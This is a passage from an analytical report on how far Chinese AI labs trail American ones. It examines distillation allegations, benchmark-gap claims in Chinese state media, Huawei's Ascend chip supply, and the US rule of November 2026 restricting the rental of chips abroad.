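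Distillation also can't have replaced the main training run. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 160 billion tokens, about half a percent of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train Pro. In its February account, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

A small amount of good data can still make a big difference in post-training. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that new fine-tuning, with no change to the architecture, lifted V4-Flash past the much larger Pro on independent tests. DeepSeek says that the substantive changes in its post-training of V4.1-Flash were all in the data, with no new algorithms. It describes automated systems that create tasks and practice environments and, for V4, the distillation of its own specialist models into one. Neither account rules out the use of outputs from American models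 as well. Expert labelling was one of the things DeepSeek found hardest to afford, so copied answers would have been especially useful there, saving money and time more than chips.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, added that the advisory gave no evidence.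 The advisory does list models, dates and methods, so this claim is too strong, but outsiders can't check most of these details.

Some analysts give more credit to engineering. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum said that Chinese labs had made attention about ten times more efficient because they had less compute, while US labs initially used more compute to run an inefficient technique. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures companies' use of AI, said that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost.

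Kanitkar's figures would be the same whether the models were good because of clever design or copied answers. Burke's claim is easier to test, because anyone can download V4 and measure its cache, and training on Claude's answers would not shrink it. The savings in memory and computation are DeepSeek's own work, built partly on published research, so a Chinese columnist at 巨潮WAVE overstated the role of distillation in June by writing that DeepSeek and other Chinese labs, short of chips, could cut costs only that way. The most important question for the lag, how much of the models' ability on hard tasks came from American outputs, is still unanswered.

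## Estimates from state research bodies and official media

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article of 9 October in the state-run English-language newspaper, reported that the release of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September had brought the best Chinese models within about 3% of their American rivals on test scores, the smallest gap on record. An American company calculated the figure, so it is not an official Chinese estimate, and it does not measure the US lead in time.

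Chinese state institutes publish their own assessments. They mostly compare abilities, investment or national computing power, and seldom say how many months China is behind.

### Where the 3% figure comes from

Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg, published the figure on 5 October. He used LiveBench, a public benchmark made up of questions, puzzles and tasks. According to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an account by the Shanghai news site Guancha, V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and the best model, one of Anthropic's, scored 83.4:

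(83.4 − 81.1) ÷ 83.4 ≈ 2.8%

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in the year and about 9% in May. Its June figure was 6%, then a record low, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

China Daily credited Bloomberg Intelligence but did not name LiveBench or print the two scores. It also left out Lea's warnings that such rankings change and that Chinese developers may struggle to make money however well their models score. Guancha printed both warnings, under a headline about the record-low US lead. 凤凰网科技's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) added that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. V4.1-Flash came sixth, so comparing only the best US and Chinese models leaves out four other foreign models that scored higher than V4.1-Flash.

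The "record" applies only to Bloomberg's own series. The same China Daily article cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. That is smaller than the October figure, and Bloomberg's own figure in March was probably still above 9%. The two organisations must have measured different things, so their numbers can't be combined into one trend.

State-linked writers have also emphasized the Stanford figure. In April, Cheng (2026), who also wrote the October article, said in *Report affirms China's AI rise* that the index signalled "the end of a long-assumed US lead in AI", even though the United States had invested 23 times as much as China. In August, two researchers at a Renmin University institute published an essay in China Daily. The Chinese version, *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* (申 and 董, 2026), declares in its headline that the two countries are now running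 side by side. A 2.7% gap can't establish that without an estimate of how long it takes to close.

### What a 3% difference in score means for the lag

The lag is the time since an American model first scored 81.1 on the same test. The news accounts of Lea's report don't include that date, so the table shows the estimated lag under several assumptions about how fast the best American models were gaining points.

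| Points gained per month by the best US models | Lag implied by a gap of 2.3 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1 month |
| 1 | About 2 months |
| 0.5 | About 5 months |
| 0.25 | About 9 months |

A gap of 3% is therefore compatible with all but the longest estimates in the earlier sections. Epoch AI has found that the lag averages seven months and has never been less than four.

A score gap can also shrink while the lag stays the same. Models usually gain points more slowly near the top of a benchmark, because the questions they still get wrong are the hardest. Suppose American models gained one point a month in spring and half a point a month in autumn. If the gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.3 over that time, the lag would have been 4.6 months in both seasons.

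The percentage also doesn't show how the models do on hard tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash missed 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's model missed. To take an extreme case, suppose 80 of the 100 points came from tasks that both models do perfectly. Anthropic's model would then have earned 3.4 of the other 20 points and DeepSeek's 1.1, about a third as many. The real division is surely less lopsided, but customers who pay extra for the best model usually do so for the hard tasks.

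### A state institute's own tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its own benchmark and published results in January 2026 in its yearly AI industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*. CAICT found that leading Chinese language models were about level with foreign ones in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning, and it called the lag in reasoning one of the main reasons for the overall gap. It charted both abilities over time but did not convert either difference into months.

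This is more informative than the 3% figure, because it shows where Chinese models are weak. The admission is also fairly believable, because it comes from a government institute that spends much of the same report describing Chinese progress. 蒋, 鲁, 吴 and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告*, for which they tested more than 30 American and Chinese models at the University of Hong Kong. American models led overall in advanced reasoning, including olympiad mathematics, although ByteDance's Doubao was among the world's best at problems that combine pictures and text.

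Both tests are now old. CAICT's test covered models available in December 2025, before DeepSeek released V4 or Moonshot released Kimi K3. Chinese models may have improved a lot at reasoning since then, though American models have improved too.

In May, Yu Xiaohui, then president of CAICT, sounded more confident in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), an article for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory. He claimed that leading Chinese companies and research teams can often match and overtake rivals on key technologies within one or two "iteration cycles", and that for top models this cycle had shrunk from months to weeks since 2024.

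Yu's estimate, which would put China only weeks behind if taken literally, is about single technologies. A lab can copy a new training method in weeks and still need many months to build a model as good as the inventor's. Tencent's Yao Shunyu had allowed a few months even for copying a proven technique. Cycles are also an awkward unit for a lag because their length can change. If American labs start releasing new versions twice as often, a Chinese lab that stays six months behind will be twice as many cycles behind.

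Yu was more candid in an interview that China Daily quoted in October, after he had left the presidency. He called Chinese models "broadly comparable" with the leading foreign ones in basic capabilities, but said they were weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools, and that China still lagged in original innovation. The first part of his assessment closely matches CAICT's January results. The interview adds the weakness in tool use, which matters because agents do most of their work with tools.

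CCID, another institute under the industry ministry, used a much vaguer measure. Its forecast for the AI industry, published in *China Electronics News* in January 2026, placed China's overall strength in the global "first tier" and cited an industry worth more than 900 billion yuan with over 5,300 companies. The United States is also in the first tier, so the ranking does not distinguish between them.

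### Academics who speak for themselves

Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, gave the shortest estimate of the lag in the China Daily article. He said China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek but only two or three months behind since then, which he equated with one generation of models. China Daily did not say when he made the remark. He may have been thinking of early 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, because he attributed the change to that breakthrough. Kai-Fu Lee also estimated a lag of three months that spring, but only for some core technologies.

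Zhang's estimate is his own and not Tsinghua's or the government's. He did not name the models or tests he had in mind.

In the same article, Tang Jie said that China still has to catch up in high-end chips, the basic design of AI systems and the wider technology ecosystem. The newspaper called him a Tsinghua computer scientist and did not mention that he founded Zhipu (Z.ai), one of the companies it praised for nearing the frontier. In January he had told the Beijing summit that the gap might still be widening. His October remarks fit that view, but the newspaper put them near the end of an article about how quickly the gap was closing.

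Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, named similar weaknesses in August. In *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), an interview with Guancha, she said China was weak in core technology, in turning AI into industrial products, and in its international ecosystem. She also thought further American pressure could backfire by leading Chinese developers to stop chasing closed American models and compete to lead the world's open ones instead. This is a political scientist's forecast about strategy, and it could come true however far China lags behind the United States in AI.

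### Are chips the main obstacle?

State-linked sources treat chips as one obstacle among several more often than Liang Wenfeng does.

| Source | Lag | Obstacles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, January 2026 | None given | About a tenth of US investment; no single main obstacle | Design models, software and chips together, and share the designs |
| Yu in *Qiushi*, May 2026 | One or two cycles, for key technologies | Smaller gains from adding scale | Efficiency and wide application |
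| Yu, quoted in October 2026 | None given | Chips with incompatible software; too little original innovation | Implies a common software system |
| Zhang Yaqin, 2026 | Two to three months | Models still need compute and data | Lighter models with better designs |
| Tang Jie, October 2026 | None given | High-end chips, basic model design, ecosystem | More breakthroughs that start in China |

National totals may be one reason some of them worry less about chips. According to 巨潮WAVE, CAICT counted 2,400 exaflops of computing power in the United States in early 2025 and 1,053 in China. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) The US total is only about 2.3 times China's. But the same column puts the number of high-end chips available in China at an eighth of the American number, and Liang told investors that DeepSeek had a twentieth of the US compute.

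These ratios don't necessarily conflict. A national total can include weak chips, small installations and machines that do ordinary computing, few of which would help train a frontier model. It also doesn't show how many chips each company has. The ratio of 2.3 is a reasonable measure of how much computing the two economies can do, but a poor measure of how large a model their best labs can train.

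The national total looks even less useful given what Yu said about software. He told his interviewer that China has built a lot of computing capacity, but developers can't easily use all of it. Chinese chips often run on different software systems, so engineers have to adapt a model again for each kind. A lab with 10,000 chips of each of three incompatible types would have 30,000 in total, but it might be able to use only 10,000 of them for a single training run.

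CAICT recognised how fast American compute was growing. It noted in January that xAI had installed 230,000 Nvidia chips in one cluster and was building another whose first phase would have 550,000. But it expected electricity to limit further growth, and forecast that the power used by the world's largest clusters would grow about fourfold a year. China has plenty of electricity, so this constraint would favour it in the long run, though spare power doesn't help labs that can't buy the chips.

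### Domestic chips and shared clusters

The official line is self-reliance. *牢牢掌握人工智能发展和治理主动权* (2026), a March article in the *People's Daily*, repeats Xi Jinping's instruction that China should develop its technology independently while still cooperating with other countries. For compute, this means building large clusters from Chinese chips.

In October the state news agency Xinhua reported from a computing conference in Chengdu in *算力成底座、AI进实验室* (2026). Li Bin, a senior vice-president of the computer maker Sugon, said that his company had opened a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI cards in July. The cluster had already supported more than 300 science and engineering simulations, as well as training runs on the order of 10,000 cards.

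A shared cluster could ease a problem that Liang described, that China's chips are divided among too many companies. If 20 labs each need 50,000 cards for one month a year, a cluster of 100,000 could serve them all, whereas separate clusters would take a million cards. But labs also run daily experiments that can't wait for a turn. Li was promoting his own company's machine, and the training he described used roughly a tenth of it. Keeping 100,000 cards working on one model is much harder, since a single failure can interrupt the whole run. The number of cards also doesn't show how powerful each one is.

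CAICT reported that some Chinese chips ran DeepSeek's R1 with accuracy close to that of a system based on Nvidia's H800, and concluded that they were good enough for industrial use. The accuracy result doesn't show how fast or cheaply the chips run R1, or whether they can train a model.

### Efficiency and new mathematics

Yu and CAICT argued that adding scale now brings smaller gains, so efficiency matters more. Yu accepted that more compute generally makes better models, but cited DeepSeek as proof that engineering can achieve top performance at low cost. CAICT went further in January, writing that scaling was unlikely to bring a qualitative change in the short term. As evidence, it noted that three Chinese models, from Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group, had reached a trillion parameters without a leap like that of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

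That evidence is weak, because training compute depends on active parameters, not the total. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about 32 billion active parameters, while Liang gave a figure of 800 billion for the largest American models. The Chinese models are therefore little guide to what happens when a lab scales up as far as American labs have. Zhang Yaqin was more careful in *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* (2026), a January article in a Guiyang newspaper. He welcomed China's turn towards lighter and cheaper models but said that the scaling law had not failed and that AI still needed compute and data as its base.

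Liu Ruochuan, Dong Bin and Yuan Yang (2026) argued in *数学与人工智能共赴无尽前沿* that bigger models, more data and more compute may not be the only route to better AI, and urged China to give mathematics priority. Their article appeared in November in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a magazine from the publisher of *Qiushi*. As an example, they cited the method of Wu Wenjun, a Chinese mathematician who turned geometry theorems into algebraic equations that a computer could work through by fixed rules. They asked whether an undiscovered design could do with very few parameters what now takes hundreds of billions.

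Wu's method can prove many theorems with a short set of rules. It works because the geometry problems it handles translate neatly into equations, but nobody knows how to translate writing a legal contract or finding a fault in a large program that way. The three authors raised their design as a possibility worth attention and did not claim to have found it. If a Chinese team did find such a design, export controls would matter much less, at least until American labs copied it and ran it on more chips.

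### Wide application

The government's best-known AI policy promotes the use of AI, regardless of who has the best model. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, issued in August 2025, call for AI throughout industry, consumer services, public administration and science, and build on China's large data supply and broad manufacturing base. Commentators often present this as a different kind of strength. An opinion article on 环球网, the website of the state-run *Global Times*, describes the US as strong in basic breakthroughs and China as better at coordination and large-scale use.

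Using AI in industry could help Chinese models improve. Yu argued that factories supply both demand and good training data. This is convincing for models that inspect steel or schedule trucks, since factories have data that American labs can't get. It is less clear that such data would help with general reasoning, where CAICT found China behind. Wider use also takes up more compute, so a successful AI Plus policy could leave labs such as Alibaba's with even less for research.

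China Daily also cited heavy use as a sign of catching up. V4.1-Flash had handled about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on OpenRouter, more than any other model on the service, which lets developers choose among many companies' models. Developers choose on price as well as quality, so the figure is better evidence of good value than of a short lag.

### Why officials and lab heads sound different

State-linked scientists sounded much more worried in 2024. That April, Sun Ninghui, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in a lecture to the Standing Committee of China's national legislature that the United States had long led in the core abilities of AI while China followed, and that the gap would last a long time. He put China's main computing chips two to three generations behind and named the US ban on high-end chips as one of the central difficulties. The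 same month, *从基础智能到通用智能* (缪, 王, 杨 et al., 2024) called China backward in generative AI and analysed the country's gaps in compute, data, algorithms and ecosystem. Its proposed remedies included energy-efficient computing and models for particular professions.

Part of the change since then surely reflects the enormous improvement in Chinese models. But the audiences differ too. Sun was advising legislators, who can act on a warning. China Daily writes in English for foreigners, and a small gap suggests to them that Chinese models are worth buying and that US export controls have failed. A small gap also supports the case for cooperation. In August, China Daily published *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an essay from CISS, a Tsinghua University centre. It noted a growing perception that China was "no longer merely catching up" and urged the two countries to turn competition into cooperation.

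State institutes have mixed incentives. CAICT helps shape industrial policy, so it has some reason to report that the policy is working, but it also needs to point to remaining weaknesses to justify further work. Lab heads care about investors, customers, staff and chip supply. A founder seeking money for compute or government help can gain by describing a large gap, as Liang and Tang did, while a founder selling a model may prefer to describe a small one.

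Claiming to have nearly caught up also carries a risk for China, because it could persuade Washington to tighten its controls. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* argues that governments and companies in both countries have little incentive to disclose their progress or constraints. The most credible state-linked statements are therefore specific ones that go against the speaker's interests, such as CAICT's finding on reasoning and Yu's complaint that China can't make full use of the chips it has.

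## Huawei chips and rented Nvidia chips as ways past the limit

Liang Wenfeng does not expect the chip shortage to be permanent. He told DeepSeek's investors in May that Chinese chips have a historic opportunity, according to 李 and 温. He thought China might eventually make more AI chips than any other country and sell the cheapest AI, as it already does with many manufactured goods. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, expects the shortage to last until at least 2029. Chinese labs have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, but a US rule has restricted this practice since November 2026.

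### Whether Huawei's systems match Nvidia's

According to Zhang, Liang considered Huawei's newest system, the 950 SuperPod, comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Liang said production capacity was the main constraint.

He was comparing whole systems. A single Ascend 950, the chip inside the SuperPod, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Epoch AI. Liang allowed for this when he estimated that training one of the largest models would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s.

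A SuperPod links many chips so closely that they work almost like one computer. This matters for training because the chips constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September that chips in Nvidia's 72-chip rack exchange 1.8 terabytes a second, but that the speed falls to 0.2 between racks. Huawei's links carry up to 0.8 terabytes a second between racks, he said in the same press session, transcribed in *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达*.

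Huawei also has a simulation to support its approach. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that another rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said at the same conference that a 100,000-chip cluster made of 4,000-chip SuperPods would use 2.75 times as much of its theoretical computing power as one made of eight-chip servers. But Nvidia's current systems link 72 chips, so a comparison with eight-chip servers isn't much help in judging whether Liang was right.

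Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made a similar argument to the *People's Daily* in June 2025. He said Huawei's single chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that clusters could make up for this and there was no need to worry about chips.

This argument's weakness is that it relies on using more chips, which China is short of. If a Huawei system needs four chips to do the work of one GB300, a factory must make four times as many to supply the same computing power. Liang treated capacity and performance as separate problems, but better chips would also ease the capacity problem.

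His claim about price is easier to defend, because Huawei's chips may well be the cheaper choice inside China. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for the training version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the processor in GB300 systems. If it takes four Ascends to match one B300, Huawei's chips would cost twice as much for the same work. But a Chinese lab can't simply buy B300s for $40,000. In late October, an H200 in a server cost about $110,000 in mainland China. Two Ascend 950s have roughly the same processing power as an H200 and would cost about $40,000, not counting the server and the links.

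### What DeepSeek has been able to buy

Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes. Together, the chips have about as much processing power as 8,000 H100s. It isn't clear whether Liang included them in his total of 20,000 H-equivalents.

At Epoch AI's assumed price, the whole allocation would cost around 2.2 billion yuan. Spending 20 billion yuan would take about nine allocations of that size, which helps explain why Liang doubted that DeepSeek could spend even that much on chips by the end of the year. He told the investors that he hoped DeepSeek would never have to design its own chips and could just buy them at a reasonable price.

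Liang's reasons for buying from Huawei suggest he doesn't yet think its chips are as useful as Nvidia's. ChinaTalk reports he bought them mainly to support a Chinese hardware ecosystem. He also said the bigger companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He may have meant Nvidia chips that US rules keep out of China, though any single word in the transcript could be wrong.

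The investors had doubts too. They asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about any other subject.

### Software is improving faster than supply

For years, the usual complaint about Huawei's Ascend chips was that they were hard to use. Almost all developers had learned to program with Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving a model to Ascend meant rewriting and testing a lot of code.

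Liang expected developers to solve most of these problems within a year, partly because AI can now write much of the code. DeepSeek has developed its own programming language, Tile Language, to depend less on CUDA. According to the minutes, programs written in it lose only 1% to 2% of their performance.

Liao Heng, chief scientist at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, gave a different explanation at the September press session. He said software had been a huge barrier two years earlier, but models had since become so intricate that standard tools no longer ran them efficiently, even on Nvidia's chips. The leading labs therefore had to write more specialised code in new languages anyway, and cared less about CUDA.

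Both explanations apply best to labs with excellent engineers. DeepSeek can write its own language, but a bank or a small startup probably can't. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software is still far less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably fall short of their specifications in practice. But Liao said Huawei was approaching parity with Nvidia on software and might even have reached it.

### Why China can't make more chips quickly

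An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and memory that supplies them with data. A factory prints many dies on a round wafer, cuts them apart and discards the faulty ones. Another factory then packages the good dies with the memory. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished chips.

The first difficulty is lithography, the step that prints a chip's circuits. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slower and makes errors more likely. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold lead through 2030.

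Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, accepted this limit early. He said in 2024 that China certainly wouldn't get chips of the 3- or 5-nanometre generations and would do very well to solve 7-nanometre production. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations.)

Yield, the share of dies that work, is the next difficulty. One defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall randomly on the wafer:

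yield ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, whereas the 950 has two of about 400. If a factory had 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), about 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work, so the smaller design would get 70% more usable silicon from each wafer. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, it would get only 14% more. Smaller dies therefore help a factory with many defects much more than one with few, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose them. However, they also give each chip less processing power.

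The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) had already called it Huawei's bottleneck. US controls restrict imports, and the main Chinese producer, CXMT, was making very little at the start of 2026. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory, but will probably use up the stockpile this year.

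### Most of Huawei's 2026 chips are better for serving than for training

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR doesn't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce, so it moves data slowly. This matters least when a model is processing a user's prompt, because the chip does many calculations for each piece of data it fetches. Generating the answer requires much faster memory. The 950DT has HBM, and Huawei intends it mainly for training.

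| Chip | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Memory | Main use | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper memory, 1.6 terabytes a second | Serving, especially reading prompts | 375,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, about twice as fast | Serving or training | 345,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | Mostly Chinese HBM, 4 terabytes a second | Training, generating answers | 160,000 |
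| Total | 1,500,000 | | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI published the total of 880,000. The split in the last column is a rough calculation, made by counting each 950 as half an H100 and assigning the rest of the total to the 910C.

Only about a fifth of Huawei's output, by either measure, is the version meant for training. Liang's largest model would need 200,000 of these chips, or nearly two-thirds of the year's supply, for a single training run. Liao expects China to have six or seven frontier labs within two years, all trying to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters. If each lab wanted 200,000 chips, together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million. Huawei is already testing a cluster of 256,000 chips for this kind of training.

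Even the 320,000 may not arrive this year. Wang said in his September speech that the 950 SuperPod was already in large-scale commercial use, but Xu told reporters at the same conference that Huawei was still testing the 950DT SuperPods and would start supplying them in volume in late 2026 or early 2027. Wang may have been counting systems with the 950PR. For training, Xu's account is more useful, and he expected many labs to start training on the 950DT in 2027.

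Huawei can do more to relieve the shortage of chips for serving. If Alibaba moves its customers to Ascend chips, it can use more of its Nvidia chips for research, unless new customers use up the extra capacity.

### How long Huawei expects the shortage to last

Xu thought the world's supply of AI computing equipment would catch up with demand in about 2029, and that China might take somewhat longer. He said the whole industry had been unprepared for the AI boom, so memory and optical parts were scarce everywhere. Huawei could not come close to meeting Chinese demand, so it had no plans to expand broadly abroad. It would supply labs with as many chips as it could make.

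Xu's view is much less encouraging than Liang's, although both broadly agree that supply is the problem. Xu had a strong incentive to tell customers that they could soon rely on Huawei, which makes his caution more believable. He was also answering a narrower question than whether China will catch up. Supply and demand balance when customers can buy the chips they want at the going price. Chinese labs could reach that point and still have much less compute than American labs, because each chip would be weaker and the labs might have less money to spend.

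Epoch AI expects the difference in output to remain huge. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028, Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable HBM as China produces, down from 73 times in 2026, but it will also get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 ≈ 100 times the computing power

With only Chinese memory, Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, it would have 11 times as much memory in total, and would still produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

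These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia, so they don't measure the ratio between American and Chinese compute. Nvidia sells to customers worldwide, including some in China. China has other chip designers, and American labs also use chips from Google and others. The forecast for 2028 assumes that Chinese memory makers expand roughly as planned. But Epoch AI's forecast would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Huawei to match Nvidia by then.

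Wang said that the training version of Huawei's next chip, the 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, with twice the performance. The extra performance would help, but an earlier release doesn't solve the memory shortage. Huawei later plans to stack logic dies vertically to get around SMIC's limits on printing, though Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip that uses this technique before 2030.

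### How Chinese labs rented Nvidia chips abroad

Sellers already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, but a Malaysian company could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese lab. The lab's engineers could work from Beijing, send code and data over the internet and download the trained model.

American export law left room for renting Nvidia chips because it treated cloud computing as a service. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The chips never entered China, so no license was needed. BIS now makes some claims about the legality of past arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls contestable, so operators can't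 be sure it will treat all of those arrangements as lawful.

Renting chips abroad was especially useful for training. A lab could move training to another country without users noticing, and use Nvidia's latest chips, which it couldn't legally import.

Chinese companies feared that a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to restrict their access to rented Nvidia chips. In early November 2026, a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve Nvidia capacity overseas, and smaller labs were considering approaching suppliers in South-East Asia, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), which relied on three unnamed people.

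### What the US rule of November 2026 changes

The US government published the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters in China. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

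12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit allows a data centre to provide the equivalent of 760 H800s, which is too little for frontier training. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3 in about two months. With 760, the run would have taken five months. The main training run for V4 Pro, at roughly eight million chip-hours, would have taken about 14 months. Newer chips wouldn't help, because the limit is on processing power. A data centre could provide only about 330 B200s before reaching it.

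A lab might try to rent 760 chips in each of ten places, but the rule adds together data centres that operators have linked to share work. Unlinked centres may still be able to serve Chinese customers below the threshold, and Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider whether to separate that capacity. Chips spread across unlinked centres could be useful for small experiments or for serving users, but not much use for one big training run, which needs fast connections between all its chips.

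The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because US officials think smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there to China. American companies that run data centres in those countries are exempt from this requirement, as The Business Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported.

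Chinese labs may still be able to use the chips they were already renting. Existing data centres have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". A data centre could in theory ignore the deadline and keep its present chips running, but it would risk being unable to buy the next generation, and for most operators that risk would far outweigh the gain.

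Some Asian data centres are already looking for American customers. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, said that they were "trying to broker it into the US", according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour, though part of that fall may have other causes. If American labs rent the capacity that Chinese labs give up, the rule will increase American labs' compute as well as reducing Chinese labs' compute.

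The Chinese government objected immediately. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to 蔺's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). The commerce ministry said the restrictions disrupted global chip supply chains, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement includes an estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies might lose.

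### Moonshot expects to release models half as often

The closest thing to such an estimate comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites people who know Moonshot's plans. They said Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

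This suggests that Moonshot does much of its development abroad. If compute alone determined the time between releases, doubling that time would mean losing half of the company's compute. But some of the work, such as preparing data, probably takes just as long with fewer chips. If so, overseas chips must provide more than half of Moonshot's development compute, assuming it would still plan equally ambitious models without them.

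The forecast describes the worst case. Data centres may obtain licences or keep some capacity below the threshold, and Moonshot may find more chips in China. The sources are also unnamed, so it is hard to tell whether they had a reason to exaggerate, such as wanting to persuade Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips.

A longer interval between releases doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag. Between releases, a lab's best model stays the same while American models improve, so its lag grows by a month every month. A new release then reduces the lag by however much American progress it covers:

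lag at next release = lag at last release + months between releases − months of US progress covered

Suppose Moonshot has a lag of four months whenever it releases a model. The table compares what could happen if the interval doubled.

| | Months between releases | US progress each release covers | Lag at three successive releases | Lag just before the second and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 6 months | 4, 4, 4 | 10, 10 |
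| Fewer, bigger steps | 12 | 12 months | 4, 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| Same steps, half as often | 12 | 6 months | 4, 10, 16 | 16, 22 |

A headline about doubled release times could describe either the second or the third row. In the second row, Moonshot is as close to the Americans at each release as before, but its average lag rises from seven months to ten because customers wait longer for each new model. In the third row, it falls another six months behind with every release.

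The third row seems closer to what a loss of compute would do at first, since a lab with half as many chips needs twice as long to train the same model. But Moonshot could use the extra months to find more efficient methods, copy new techniques from other labs or wait for the 950DT. The result would then fall between the two rows.

Moonshot's lag also doesn't determine China's, because the best Chinese model could come from DeepSeek one month and Alibaba the next. If several labs release models at different times, users don't have to wait a year for an improvement. The rule affects all of these labs at once, but not equally. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters, so it may lose less than labs that rent.

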